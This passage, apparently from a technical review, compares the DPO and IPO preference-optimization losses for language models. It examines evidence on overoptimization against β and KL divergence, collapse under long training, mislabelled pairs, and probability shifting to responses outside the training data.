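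The sweep rules out large differences between the losses, but a modest one could be hidden in the scatter. At a win rate of 12%, 256 comparisons give a standard error of about 2 points, and Tang and colleagues acknowledge that the small differences between peaks may not be significant. Their plots show KL divergence on a logarithmic axis from about 0.3 to 1,000 nats, so a twofold difference in the position of two peaks would take up less than a tenth of the axis.

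In another experiment, Tang and colleagues trained on the original human summarization labels and had PaLM 2, Google's language model, compare 2,000 summaries with those of the reference model. All six losses reached similar peak win rates, at β between 0.1 and 1, and were roughly level in direct comparisons at β = 0.1. With 2,000 comparisons the standard error is only about 1 point, so this is firmer evidence that the peaks are close. The best β was about a tenth of the best β in the gold-model experiment on the same task, which shows how poorly β values transfer between setups.

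### Equal β and equal KL divergence

Suppose DPO and IPO follow the same curve of win rate against divergence, but at any given β the IPO run ends at a quarter of the DPO run's divergence. At a low β, where DPO ends at four times the divergence at which win rate peaks, DPO keeps 61% of the possible gain and IPO keeps all of it. At a higher β, where DPO ends at the peak, DPO gets the full gain and IPO gets 85%. A comparison at equal β would favour IPO in the first case and DPO in the second, although neither loss gives better models at a given divergence.

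Tang and colleagues found that strengthening regularization from β = 1 to β = 10 improved the best logistic runs and worsened the best squared-loss runs. Comparing the two losses at β = 1 would therefore make the squared loss look better than comparing them at β = 10.

The same reasoning explains most of what Rafailov and colleagues observed. IPO reached lower divergences at equal β, so more of its runs ended near the peak of the win-rate curve and fewer ended beyond it. A comparison at equal β would therefore show less overoptimization with IPO.

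There is also a theoretical reason to expect similar peaks. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* models the problem as choosing among responses whose true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, the expected gain cannot exceed

σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The bound covers any policy that uses the comparisons, however it was trained. Two losses applied to the same data therefore have the same ceiling. Once K passes the logarithmic term, moving further from the reference model cannot raise that ceiling. Doubling the number of comparisons adds at most 0.7 nats to the useful budget. With 92,000 pairs and p = 1, the budget is about 12 nats.

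These figures depend on a very simple model of language and should not be taken as estimates for TL;DR. In the accompanying experiments, a 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the true scores, and the square-root law fitted the results closely. Those experiments optimized separate reward models and did not include DPO or IPO. The bound is only an upper limit, so one loss could still come closer to it than another.

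Robustness at a fixed β still has some value when choosing a loss, because not everyone has the compute to sweep β. IPO at β = 0.1 probably stays closer to the reference model than DPO at β = 0.1. But a user could stay that close with either loss by adjusting β, and at the strongly regularized end of the range, staying close reduces quality.

### Why the target matters little at low β

Tang and colleagues found that at large β, the squared and truncated squared losses had a lower median KL divergence than the other losses. At small β, the six losses hardly differed. If a finite target protected models from a badly chosen β, the advantage should have been clearest when β was very small.

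The target margin at β = 0.01 is 100 nats, or 2.5 nats per token for a 40-token summary. If only the rejected summary's probability changed, each of its tokens would have to become about 12 times less likely on average. The table shows how strongly each loss pushes on a pair, as a percentage of its strength at the start of training. A negative number means the loss narrows the margin.

| Margin h (nats) | DPO, β = 0.01 | Squared, β = 0.01 | DPO, β = 1 | Squared, β = 1 |
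|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.5% | 99% | 54% | 0% |
| 5 | 97.5% | 95% | 1.3% | −400% |
| 20 | 90% | 80% | about 0% | −1,900% |
| 50 | 76% | 50% | about 0% | −4,900% |
| 100 | 54% | 0% | about 0% | −9,900% |

At β = 1, DPO has almost stopped widening a margin of 5 nats, while the squared loss strongly reduces it. At β = 0.01, the gradients of both losses on the same pair are still nearly as large as at the start of training. Both losses then widen every margin, and they train nearly the same model. The squared loss starts with a gradient four times as large as DPO's, but optimizers such as Adam and RMSProp largely cancel a constant factor.

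Quality can fall long before the margins reach 100 nats. In the companion experiment, Tang and colleagues tracked the KL divergence and the average of ½h² on the training pairs, which is the quantity both losses penalize near h = 0. In the range where the two moved together, the KL divergence rose from about 0.3 to 30 nats and ½h² from about 0.03 to 3, which corresponds to typical margins of only 0.25 to 2.5 nats. A model can therefore be 30 nats from the reference model while its margins on the training pairs are still a fortieth of the 100-nat target at β = 0.01.

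The comparison also shows that the stored pairs reflect little of the model's overall movement. If they were typical of the model's own output, the KL divergence close to the reference model would be about half the average of ½h², but the measured divergence was about ten times that average. When β was small, the size of the margins no longer predicted the divergence well.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, illustrate the breakdown with a choice among four options. The reference policy picks them with probabilities 0.5, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, and their rewards are 0.5, 1, 0 and 0. The optimal policy picks the best option 18% of the time at β = 1 and almost always at β = 0.05. For each β, they trained a policy toward the optimum and compared the gradient of the true KL divergence with that of the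 squared penalty on data from the reference policy. The gradients pointed in nearly the same direction when β was large. As β fell, they quickly became less aligned, and for some small values they pointed in partly opposite directions. When this happens, a step that reduces the penalty can increase the KL divergence.

This failure affects both DPO and IPO, so Nguyen and colleagues keep the shape of the loss and reweight the data. They multiply each pair's loss by a ratio that measures how much more likely its two responses have become under the current model, and they clip the ratio to keep it from growing too large. The weighted data then approximate what the current model would generate. They report that this reduces overoptimization, especially when regularization is weak. If the method works as reported, it suggests that, at low β, the data used to measure the margins matter more than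 whether the margins have a finite target.

### Does the 6.9B result fit?

The explanation so far is that IPO reaches different points on a similar curve. This fits the smaller Pythia models well, since IPO's win rate also rose and then fell there. It is harder to reconcile with the 6.9B runs, where IPO's win rate showed little or no decline over the whole range of β.

These runs may not have gone far enough to show a decline. Rafailov and colleagues say that IPO also controlled the KL divergence much better at this size. If even the weakest setting left the model close to the peak, its curve would rise and level off but stop before the decline. The flat top of the curve makes this more plausible, since a run at twice the best divergence loses only 8% of the gain. If the peak win rate were 60%, that would be a fall of about 5 points, within the margin of error for 256 prompts.

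This explanation is hard to reconcile with the low-β findings of Tang and colleagues. If the losses are nearly identical at small β, the IPO runs with the smallest β should have moved about as far from the reference model as the matching DPO runs, and their win rates should have fallen similarly. For IPO to stay closer, its target must have limited the margins of many pairs. That could happen if a larger model separates its training pairs more readily and so reaches the target sooner. The IPO gradient would then shrink, while DPO kept widening the margins. The smallest β in the Pythia sweep may also have been too large for the two losses to become nearly identical.

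The other possibility is that at 6.9B the squared loss gives a better model at the same divergence. The squared loss pulls back pairs whose margins have overshot the target and so concentrates on the rest, which might let a large model make better use of a given divergence. Tang and colleagues' experiments cannot rule this out, because their model was smaller than the 1B Pythia and would not have shown an advantage that appears only at scale. However, the truncated squared loss, which never pulls a margin back, performed about as well as the full squared loss in their experiments.

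Comparing 6.9B models at the same KL divergence, beyond DPO's peak, would settle the matter. Detecting a 5-point difference four times out of five would take about 1,600 prompts per model, or somewhat fewer if both models answered the same prompts. Getting enough IPO runs at that divergence might also require lowering β further or training for longer. Until someone does this, the 6.9B result is a single observation consistent with both explanations. The first requires fewer assumptions, since Rafailov and colleagues directly observed lower divergence at the same β.

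### Later sweeps

The broadest later comparison that includes both losses is *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, by Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025). They trained Llama 3.2 3B on TL;DR summaries, and 3B and 8B Llama models on UltraFeedback. For each method they tried at least six values of β and four learning rates. After this tuning, every method performed about as well as DPO or worse, and many advantages claimed in earlier papers disappeared.

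It mattered more whether a loss depends on the gap between the two responses or scores each response separately. DPO and IPO both depend on the gap. On TL;DR, GPT-4o judged 500 summaries per model, which gives a standard error of about 2 points, smaller than in the Pythia sweep but still too large to detect small differences.

These results agree with those of Tang and colleagues and extend them to models about the size of the largest Pythia. They only partly address the 6.9B question, because Gorbatovski and colleagues compared each method at its best β and so tested only the height of the peak. IPO could have the same peak as DPO and still decline more slowly beyond it, and this comparison would not show the difference. A slower decline would matter only to someone who cannot tune β carefully.

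*KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) compares the performance and KL divergence of several versions of DPO on Anthropic-HH, at β of 0.5, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.01. The comparison does not include IPO, but it shows that changes to DPO can alter the trade-off. The proposed method, ε-DPO, adjusts the strength of the KL penalty during training. Its best performance was higher than DPO's, and it performed better for a given divergence than TR-DPO, another variant. Rafailov and colleagues likewise found that adding a length penalty to DPO changed the curve, though it did not prevent overoptimization. Replacing the logistic loss with a squared one has not yet been shown to change the curve, except possibly in the 6.9B runs.

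## Prolonged training and overfitting to the training pairs

Sweeping β takes many training runs, so most developers train at one or two settings and need to know what happens if they train for too long. IPO's finite target should help most during prolonged training, because DPO keeps widening the margins of pairs that the model already orders correctly, while IPO should settle near its target. Two experiments tested this by scoring models trained with each loss at intervals during training, and their results conflicted. In one, quality collapsed under DPO's logistic loss but held steady under IPO's squared loss, while in the other only IPO collapsed.

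### Collapse under the logistic loss

Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (*Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*, 2025) trained T5-large (770 million parameters) on the human-labelled TL;DR comparisons. They trained for 20,000 steps with batches of 32 pairs, which is about seven passes over the data if the dataset was the same size as the one in the Pythia sweep. At regular intervals, they used Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra to compare the model's summaries with those of the reference model.

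Quality rose at a similar rate under both losses and peaked after about 2,000 steps. It then fell sharply under the logistic loss but stayed fairly level under the squared loss until the end of training. Agarwal and colleagues also trained with each loss without the reference model, so that the margin was log π(y_w|x) − log π(y_l|x). Quality again collapsed only under the logistic loss, so the collapse does not depend on how the margin uses π_ref.

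The decline began early. The first 2,000 steps cover 64,000 pairs, so the peak probably came before any pair was repeated. By step 5,000, less than two passes through the data, both logistic runs had collapsed. Repetition therefore cannot be the whole cause, and the Pythia sweep also showed a decline within one epoch. The learning rate finished warming up at step 2,000, so the logistic runs began to fail as soon as it reached its full value. A lower learning rate might have delayed the collapse.

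In the last training batch, margins averaged 73.2 nats for DPO and 4.7 for IPO. The DPO runs used β = 0.1, so their average margin gives βh = 7.3, which corresponds to 99.93% confidence in the recorded label. People disagree about summaries far too often to justify that confidence.

### Curvature and coverage

Agarwal and colleagues explain the difference with a theorem. Let π* be the policy that minimizes the expected loss for every pair, when the labels come from the whole population of raters. The theorem bounds how far a trained policy π can be from π*:

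KL(π* ‖ π) ≤ √(ε/c) + √(Cε/c) + (e^R/2) · Cε/c.

Here ε is the excess loss, which is the expected loss of π minus that of π*. The constant c is the curvature of the loss, C describes how well the data cover the responses that π* would give, and R bounds the size of the margins.

The proof first uses the excess loss to bound the errors in the margins. If the excess loss is ε and the curvature of the loss is at least c, the average squared error is at most 2ε/c, so the bound is tighter when the loss is more sharply curved. Under the squared loss at β = 0.5, a margin 1 nat from its target adds 0.25 to the loss. The logistic loss flattens as margins grow, so at β = 0.1 a margin can double from 73 to 146 nats while the loss changes by less than 0.001. We can therefore infer little about the size of the margins from a low logistic loss.

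The next step extends the result from the stored responses to those π* would write. If the dataset contains few of these, C is large, and a model can fit the stored pairs well while misjudging the responses that matter most. A squared loss does not remove this problem. The last step converts errors in log-probability into KL divergence, which introduces the factor e^R.

The theorem gives a reason to prefer a curved loss, but it does not predict that the logistic loss will collapse, because it only gives an upper bound and the constants are enormous. Agarwal and colleagues assume that every response's log-probability is at most R/4 in absolute value. A 40-token summary whose tokens average a log-probability of −1 requires R to be at least 160, so (e^R)/2 is at least about 10^69 for either loss.

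Each loss also has its own optimal policy, π*. The theorem addresses how close squared-loss training comes to the squared loss's optimum, and does not show that this policy produces better summaries than DPO's optimum. The squared loss assumes that the probability of winning rises linearly with the reward gap, which Agarwal and colleagues concede is less realistic than the Bradley-Terry model.

Agarwal and colleagues estimate the curvature at the end of training as 0.00066 for DPO and 2.0 for IPO. These appear to be second derivatives with respect to βh, but the theorem uses the second derivative with respect to h, which is smaller by a factor of β². With β = 0.1 for DPO and 0.5 for IPO, the curvatures become 0.0000066 and 0.5. The correction raises their ratio from about 3,000 to about 76,000, but the increase comes entirely from the different values of β. The ratio is also hard to interpret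 without the excess loss ε, which they do not report, because multiplying a loss by ten multiplies both its curvature and ε by ten and leaves the bound unchanged.

### Unequal β and a margin that does not fit

The losses were compared at different values of β, so the squared loss may have held steady only because it was regularized more strongly. Agarwal and colleagues tried β = 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0 for each loss. They found no significant difference among the three for the squared loss and showed the results for 0.5, while the logistic loss did best at 0.1. This partly addresses the concern, because it implies that the squared loss also did well at 0.1 and that raising DPO's β to 0.5 or 1.0 did not improve its result. Near h = 0, the logistic loss at β = 1.0 regularizes about as strongly as the squared loss at 0.5, so the grid included settings with similar regularization.

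However, "best" could mean the highest peak or the score at the end of training, and the appendix gives no results for individual values of β. A logistic run at β = 1.0 might have peaked lower and then declined less. Stronger regularization also remains untested. In Tang and colleagues' gold-model experiment, the logistic loss did best at β of about 10, although with human labels the best values were between 0.1 and 1.

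The margin reported for the squared loss is also hard to reconcile with β = 0.5, where the target is 2 nats but the margins in the last batch averaged 4.7. With that average, the loss on the batch must be at least (0.5 × 4.68 − 1)², or about 1.8, while the untrained model's loss is 1.0, so training would have increased the loss. The figure makes more sense at β = 0.1, where the target is 10 nats and a group of similar pairs with 73% agreement would converge to a margin of about 4.7 nats. It is unclear from the appendix which run the figure came from. If it came from a run at β = 0.1, the comparison between 73 nats and 4.7 nats is at equal β, and the squared loss's curvature would be 0.02 instead of 0.5.

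According to the appendix, both losses included an explicit KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.005, so neither run was pure DPO or IPO. The penalty did not prevent the logistic collapse. The appendix also shows that the instructions to Gemini described a rater who prefers "very short and high quality summaries". A model that became wordier would have lost comparisons for that reason alone, but Agarwal and colleagues do not report summary lengths.

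Agarwal and colleagues also do not report KL divergence, so their experiment compares the losses after the same number of steps, and the squared-loss runs may have kept their quality by staying closer to the reference model. Their result is good evidence that a squared loss with a moderate target tolerates long training, and that a developer who picks β = 0.1 and trains for too long will probably lose more quality with DPO than with the squared loss. It does not extend to weak regularization, because the smallest β they tried has a target of 10 nats. In the sweep by Tang and colleagues, which also ran for 20,000 steps, quality under the squared loss did decline when β was small enough.

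### Falling log-likelihoods

Agarwal and colleagues also tracked the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses. Under the logistic loss, both fell steeply. The log-probability of the rejected responses fell faster, so the margin kept growing and the loss kept shrinking even as the model became less likely to write the summaries people had preferred. Under the squared loss, both fell much less. Agarwal and colleagues suspect that the steep fall caused the collapse in quality, but they did not test this separately.

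In these runs, the probabilities of both the preferred and the rejected response headed towards zero, so the lost probability must have gone to other responses. This contradicts a common account of how DPO overfits. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), for example, describes overfitting as pushing the probability of the preferred response to 1 and that of the rejected response to 0.

A finite target helps keep up the preferred response's probability, but only indirectly, because the squared loss does not change when both responses' log-probabilities fall by the same amount. Once the margins are close to their targets, the gradients are small or cancel out, so little remains to push the probabilities down. DPO never reaches that point on consistent labels. Its gradient does shrink, to about 0.13% of its initial size at a margin of 73 nats, but Adafactor, the optimizer in these experiments,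 partly cancels the slowdown, as Adam does.

The margin does not show this fall, so it is a poor guide to when to stop training. *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026) compares 16 DPO configurations on tau2-bench, a benchmark for agents that use software tools. One overfitted configuration scored only 0.01 on the banking tasks. Across the configurations, the log-ratio of the preferred response, log[π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)], was a better guide for choosing a checkpoint than the margin or the accuracy. A negative value means the model is less likely than the reference model to give a correct response. The study did not include IPO, but the same measure applies to any loss that depends only on h.

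### Collapse under IPO

The strongest result against the squared loss comes from Devanathan, Nathan and Kumar (2024), in *The Paradox of Preference*. They trained Zephyr-7B, an open chat model, on 5,240 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers. People and 32 language models had labelled the same pairs, and Devanathan and colleagues trained separate models on the human labels and on GPT-4 Turbo's. Training lasted two to three epochs with batches of 16 pairs, or roughly 650 to 980 steps. GPT-4 scored the models from 1 to 10 on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions, and each result is the mean of four runs. Zephyr-7B itself scored 6.75.

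With human labels, the scores during training were:

| Share of training completed | DPO, β = 0.1 | IPO, β = 0.1 | DPO, tuned β | IPO, tuned β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 6.64 | 6.67 | 6.97 | 6.92 |
| 50% | 6.74 | 4.68 | 6.92 | 7.06 |
| 75% | 6.73 | 5.87 | 6.98 | 6.95 |
| 100% | 6.72 | 5.48 | 7.18 | 7.11 |

At the default β of 0.1, IPO's score fell by more than a point while DPO's hardly changed. With GPT-4 Turbo's labels, IPO dropped from 6.58 to 5.13 and DPO rose from 6.81 to 6.99. The training loss kept falling in every run, so IPO's decline fits Barla and colleagues' definition of overoptimization. Devanathan and colleagues write at one point that DPO overfitted to the human labels at β = 0.1, but its score fell by only 0.02 from its highest checkpoint, and they write in the abstract that DPO did not overfit.

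A short IPO run did no harm, but the damage grew as training used more pairs and therefore more steps. With a quarter of the pairs, IPO scored 6.93 on human labels and 6.95 on GPT-4 Turbo's, slightly better than DPO in both cases. With half, it scored 6.69 and 6.77, and with three quarters, 6.30 and 5.74.

Devanathan and colleagues then tried eleven values of β between 0.001 and 0.9 for the runs on all the human labels. After tuning, neither method's MT-Bench score declined, and DPO ended at 7.18 and IPO at 7.11. They conclude that DPO still outperforms IPO, but a gap of 0.07 is too small to support a ranking. They give no error bars, and DPO's score at β = 0.1 ranged from 6.54 to 6.90 as the amount of data changed, with no consistent trend. They also appear to have chosen β using the same scores they report, which would inflate both results.

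### Margins implied by the training loss

Devanathan and colleagues report the training loss at each checkpoint, which gives a lower bound on the average margin. Because DPO's loss is convex and falls as the margin h grows, an average loss of L requires an average margin of at least −log(e^L − 1)/β. On the human labels at β = 0.1, DPO's loss was 0.283 a quarter of the way through training and 0.031 at the end, so the average margin was at least about 11 nats at first and at least about 35 by the end.

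The usual implementation of IPO has a target margin of 1/(2β), which is 5 at β = 0.1, and a starting loss of 25. The loss fell to 14.8 after a quarter of the training and to 5.4 at the end. The square root of 5.4 is 2.3, so the margin of a typical pair was still 2.3 away from the target, and the average margin was between 2.7 and 7.3.

If those are nats per response, IPO would have changed the margins much less than DPO did, yet only IPO damaged the model. That would be strange but possible, because a model can drift a long way while its margins on the stored pairs stay small. The speed of training doesn't fit this reading either. With the same data and learning rate, DPO pushed the average margin past 11 nats in the first quarter of the run. IPO should have been able to reach a target of 5 nats per response by then, and its loss should have ended near zero. Instead, its margins moved toward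 the target throughout the run but never reached it.

Both facts make sense if the code averaged log-probabilities over tokens, as TRL's IPO loss did after the change in early 2024. The target would then be 5 nats per token. An average margin of 2.7 nats per token is 540 nats over a 200-token response, about fifteen times the lower bound for DPO. Most of that would have to come from making the rejected response less likely, and training that hard against ordinary chat answers could easily damage a model. Devanathan and colleagues used Hugging Face's alignment handbook, which relies on TRL, but they do not state the version or whether their code averaged, so this explanation is an inference from the losses.

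The tuned values of β support the same conclusion. Devanathan and colleagues report 0.00625 for DPO. They do not report IPO's value, but the losses narrow it down. An untrained model has an IPO loss of 1/(4β²), which is 0.31 at β = 0.9, 1 at β = 0.5 and 6.25 at β = 0.2. The tuned run had a loss of 0.577 after a quarter of the training and 0.241 at the end. At β = 0.9 the loss would have had to rise to reach 0.577, and at β = 0.2 it would have had to fall far faster than it did in the β = 0.1 run. Of the values they tried, 0.5 therefore fits best, which gives a target of 1.

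Starting from β = 0.1, tuning seems to have lowered DPO's β by a factor of 16 and raised IPO's by a factor of 5. The tuned runs may still have ended with similar margins. DPO's final loss of 0.219 implies an average margin of at least 225 nats. IPO's final loss implies an average margin of 0.5 to 1.5, which is 100 to 300 nats for a 200-token response if the unit is nats per token. Under this reading, β = 0.1 was too high for DPO and too low for IPO, and the collapse resulted from a badly scaled target rather than a general weakness of squared losses.

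The DPO runs also suggest that wide margins are not harmful in themselves. The run with margins of at least 225 nats scored 7.18, while the run at β = 0.1, whose loss implies margins of only 35 nats, scored 6.72. But in the experiment of Agarwal and colleagues, a model with margins of 73 nats had collapsed. The same margin can correspond to very different amounts of damage in the two experiments, because summaries are much shorter than chat answers and T5-large is about a ninth the size of Zephyr-7B.

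Devanathan and colleagues repeated part of the comparison on larger datasets at the default β. After training on the 61,135 pairs of UltraFeedback, DPO scored 7.23 and IPO 6.81. With three quarters of the data, DPO scored 7.42 and IPO 5.85. On 100,000 pairs from Stanford Human Preferences, a dataset of Reddit comments, both losses lowered the model's score, to 6.44 with DPO and 6.20 with IPO. With less of that data, IPO scored slightly higher than DPO. IPO's default β was therefore risky on more than one dataset, though the damage varied unpredictably.

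### Repeated epochs of DPO

Later studies also find that DPO's performance declines with repeated training, but they often omit IPO. Barla and colleagues trained models of 7 to 34 billion parameters on UltraFeedback and compared their answers with those of the initial model on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark that uses a language model as judge. With every model, DPO's win rate rose for the first few epochs and then dropped significantly. Stopping at the lowest evaluation loss did not select the best checkpoint.

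Their own method, PEPO, avoided the decline without a finite target. It splits the preference pairs among several small sets of added weights and trains each set on its own share with a slightly shifted logistic loss. When the model generates text, PEPO gives each possible next token the lowest probability any trained version assigns it, then rescales the probabilities. A quirk that one version learned from its own pairs has little effect, because the others did not train on those pairs. With two or three versions, depending on the model, the win rate rose and then levelled off.

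Barla and colleagues say that losses with a bounded minimizer, such as IPO, can help in practice but are not guaranteed to prevent overoptimization. Their main experiments do not include IPO, so they do not show whether it would have prevented the decline. PEPO's results do show that training with the logistic loss can run for many epochs without such a decline if something else limits the effect of memorization.

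In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), DPO and a reweighted version called WPO also did worse after training on the full dataset than after 100,000 samples. The paper suggests overfitting to the training prompts as a possible cause but does not test it.

### Wrong labels

IPO bounds the margin that a mislabelled pair trains the model towards, but not the pair's gradient when the model disagrees with the label. It therefore has the advantage only once the model has memorized the wrong labels. IPO is nevertheless often recommended when some labels are wrong, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* justifies this by claiming that a mislabelled pair has "bounded influence" under IPO, which is true of the margin but not of the gradient. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) lists several methods designed for noisy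 preferences. One of them, Hölder-DPO, takes the opposite approach to IPO by using a redescending loss, in which the gradient from an extreme outlier falls back towards zero.

The recommendation has some experimental support. Afzali, Afsharrad and colleagues (2025), in *One Goal, Many Challenges*, trained Llama-2-7B for three epochs on 7,000 UltraFeedback pairs. They made 30% or 50% of the data misleading by adding pairs in which the preferred response was much longer than the rejected one. All methods used β = 0.5. A version of GPT-4 then compared answers to 150 prompts with those of the supervised fine-tuned model:

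| Method | Win rate, 30% misleading | Win rate, 50% misleading |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 36.2% | 35.5% |
| IPO | 45.2% | 43.3% |
| cDPO | 33.5% | 29.4% |
| rDPO | 57.0% | 58.3% |

IPO beat DPO by 8 to 9 points, but with 150 prompts the standard error of that difference is nearly 6 points. Both win rates were below 50%, so neither loss improved on the starting model. IPO's win rate also fell slightly more than DPO's as the share of misleading data rose from 30% to 50%. Its advantage may therefore have little to do with noise, but Afzali and colleagues report no run on clean data to test this. Answer length does not explain the advantage, since IPO's answers were shorter than DPO's at 30% and slightly longer at 50%.

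The results for the other two methods, cDPO and rDPO, make it harder to credit the finite target. cDPO, the logistic loss with smoothed labels, has a finite optimum and did worst. rDPO did best, although it pushes for wide margins more persistently than DPO. It subtracts a multiple of the loss for the reversed label, so its gradient doesn't vanish as the margin grows. However, the rDPO model also gave the longest answers, which may have influenced the judge. The cDPO result may reflect a mistake, because the formula that Afzali and colleagues print gives the reversed label more weight than the recorded one. Their IPO formula is also unusual. Its target is 1/(2β²), which is 2 nats at β = 0.5, while the standard target would be 1 nat.

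A second experiment swapped the labels of 5%, 10% or 15% of the pairs in a dataset about harmful requests and scored the answers with a reward model, where lower is better. DPO scored 3.51, 3.64 and 3.67, and IPO scored 3.34, 3.25 and 3.57. IPO scored better each time, but the gaps are small and have no error bars.

Devanathan and colleagues tested DPO and cDPO with swapped labels, but not IPO. On the Chatbot Arena data with GPT-4 Turbo's labels, DPO scored 6.99 on MT-Bench with clean labels and 7.08 with half of them swapped. Swapping half the labels at random removes all information about which response is better, so the score on this dataset barely depends on whether the labels are correct. MT-Bench could therefore detect damage to the model on this dataset, but not whether the model had learned the preferences. On UltraFeedback, where the labels did matter, swapping half of them cut DPO's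 score from 7.23 to 6.40. cDPO, which has a finite optimum, scored 6.33 in the same test, so the finite optimum did not help in that case.

The most carefully repeated comparison showed no clear difference between DPO, IPO and SLiC. In *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, Im and Li (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B for two epochs with each loss, using data from Anthropic's tests of model behaviour. They swapped between 0 and 50% of the labels, in steps of 5 percentage points, and averaged each result over ten runs. They measured accuracy as the share of held-out pairs with a positive margin. For all three losses, accuracy held up under moderate noise, then fell roughly linearly to chance at 50%.

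The type of data mattered more. Im and Li measured the distance between the model's internal representations of prompts where one answer was right and prompts where the other was. The distance was 18.3 for statements about acausal trade and 5.1 for statements about removing safety precautions, and accuracy withstood much more noise on the acausal trade statements. Their theory explains why the choice of loss makes so little difference. It covers training that stops while margins are small and the loss is still within a constant factor of its starting value. Near h = 0, a swapped pair pulls exactly as hard as a correct one, but in the opposite direction, under every loss in the family, so with 30% of labels swapped, the average pull on a group of similar pairs drops to 40% of its clean strength under both DPO and IPO.

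## Probability on responses outside the training pairs

In Agarwal and colleagues' TL;DR runs, both the preferred and the rejected summaries became less likely. A finite target does not prevent this, because it constrains only the difference between the two log-probabilities. That probability moves to responses outside the dataset, which neither loss has a term for.

### A common fall leaves the loss unchanged

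Suppose β = 0.1, so that IPO's target margin is 10 nats, and training has raised the preferred response's log-probability by 2 nats relative to π_ref and lowered the rejected one's by 8. The squared loss is zero and the DPO loss is 0.31. If both log-probabilities then fall by a further 20 nats, to 18 and 28 nats below their values under π_ref, the margin h is still 10 and neither loss changes. Nothing in IPO pushes the two responses back up, although the preferred one is now 65 million times less likely than under π_ref.

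Lowering the probability of one stored response frees almost no probability for other responses. If the tokens of a 200-token response have an average log-probability of −1, the whole response has a probability of e^(−200). The drop matters because the same parameters also determine the probabilities of similar responses. Cutting each token's probability by only about 10% makes a 200-token response 20 nats less likely. If every response that π_ref would normally write became 20 nats less likely, the trained model would write one of them about twice in a billion attempts.

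When π_ref wrote both responses in each pair, simple algebra separates the common fall from the margin. Let K be KL(π_ref ‖ π), the average of log[π_ref(y|x)/π(y|x)] over text from the reference model. This is the KL divergence with the two models' roles exchanged. The log-ratios of the stored responses then average −K, so on average

- log-ratio of the preferred response = h/2 − K
- log-ratio of the rejected response = −h/2 − K

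In the example, K rises from 3 to 23 nats while h stays at 10. IPO sets a target for h but does not constrain K.

The formula also shows that a falling likelihood is not always a sign of damage. Rafailov and colleagues point out that developers usually fine-tune π_ref on the preferred responses, so the average log-ratio of those responses is about −K and must fall as the model moves away from π_ref. They estimated K this way for their Pythia runs and plotted win rate against its square root. As K grew, the win rate rose and then fell, so the summaries initially improved even as the likelihood of the preferred responses fell.

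### The null-space argument

Rafailov and colleagues make the same point with linear algebra. List the change log π − log π_ref for every possible prompt and response in a vector v. Each training pair corresponds to a row q with +1 at the preferred response, −1 at the rejected one and 0 everywhere else, so h = q·v. The total loss is the sum of g(βq·v) over the pairs. If a vector u satisfies q·u = 0 for every pair, adding u to v leaves the loss unchanged. Such vectors form the null space of the matrix of rows. This space is very large because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^188 sequences of 40 tokens, while the TL;DR dataset has 92,000 pairs.

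They prove that the loss has infinitely many minima that put weight on responses outside the data. The proof requires that every prompt have at least one such response, and that some vector in the null space change only responses in the data. They describe the second condition as harder to meet and use contradictory labels to satisfy it, but any set of pairs satisfies it, because subtracting the same amount from every response in the data leaves every margin unchanged.

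The result about several minima applies to DPO only when the training data contains contradictory labels, because DPO has no finite minimum when the labels are consistent. IPO has a minimum even with consistent labels, so the argument applies more directly to IPO.

Their example has one prompt, three responses and two contradictory labels: y₁ beats y₂, and y₂ beats y₁. The loss depends only on the ratio of the probabilities of y₁ and y₂. Both (0.5, 0.5, 0) and, in the limit, (0, 0, 1) minimize it, although the dataset contains no information about y₃. With a uniform reference policy, training would start at a minimum and leave the policy unchanged, so the example shows that the loss permits moving all probability to y₃, but not that training would do so.

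A version with consistent labels is closer to ordinary IPO. It keeps the uniform reference, sets β = 0.5 and uses only the label that y₁ beats y₂. The target margin is 2 nats, so any policy that makes y₁ about 7.4 times as likely as y₂ has zero loss. One such policy gives the three responses probabilities of 0.59, 0.08 and 0.33, and another gives them 0.0088, 0.0012 and 0.99.

### A tree with one preference pair

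To see where training moves probability, Rafailov and colleagues built a toy version of text generation. At each step, a recurrent network chooses one of three actions based on the actions taken so far. The starting state leads to three states and those lead to nine, after which any action ends the sequence. They fitted the network to three demonstration sequences and then trained it on one preference between two of them, using DPO, IPO or SLiC with β set to 0.01, 0.1 or 0.5.

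With all three losses, training moved much of the probability to a few sequences outside the pair. The trends were similar at every β. The preferred sequence could also lose much of its probability. Individual runs were noisy, and in one DPO run at β = 0.1 the preferred sequence kept a substantial share.

The task did not require any of this leakage. If the fitted network gave each demonstration a probability of about a third, the preferred sequence's log-probability could rise by at most 1.1 nats. At β = 0.1, IPO could still reach its target by moving nearly all of the rejected sequence's probability to the preferred one, leaving the preferred sequence at 0.67 and the rejected one at 0.00003.

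Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment with 100 random seeds per method in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*. On average, both DPO and IPO raised the probability of sequences outside the pair. These sequences include the third demonstration, which the network had learned to produce, so not all of the movement was towards unfamiliar behaviour. They also tried KTO, a loss that scores preferred and rejected responses separately and so does not depend only on the gap between them. Under KTO, the preferred sequence became more likely and they saw no leakage.

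The similarity between the losses is expected with a single pair. With small, plain gradient steps, DPO and IPO move the network along the same path and differ only in speed and stopping point. When both reach a margin of 10 nats from the same starting point, the two networks are identical and have leaked the same amount of probability to other responses. IPO can reduce this leakage only by stopping sooner, and at β = 0.01 its target of 100 nats barely limits training. With many pairs, the paths diverge because the two losses weight the pairs differently.

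### When both responses fall together

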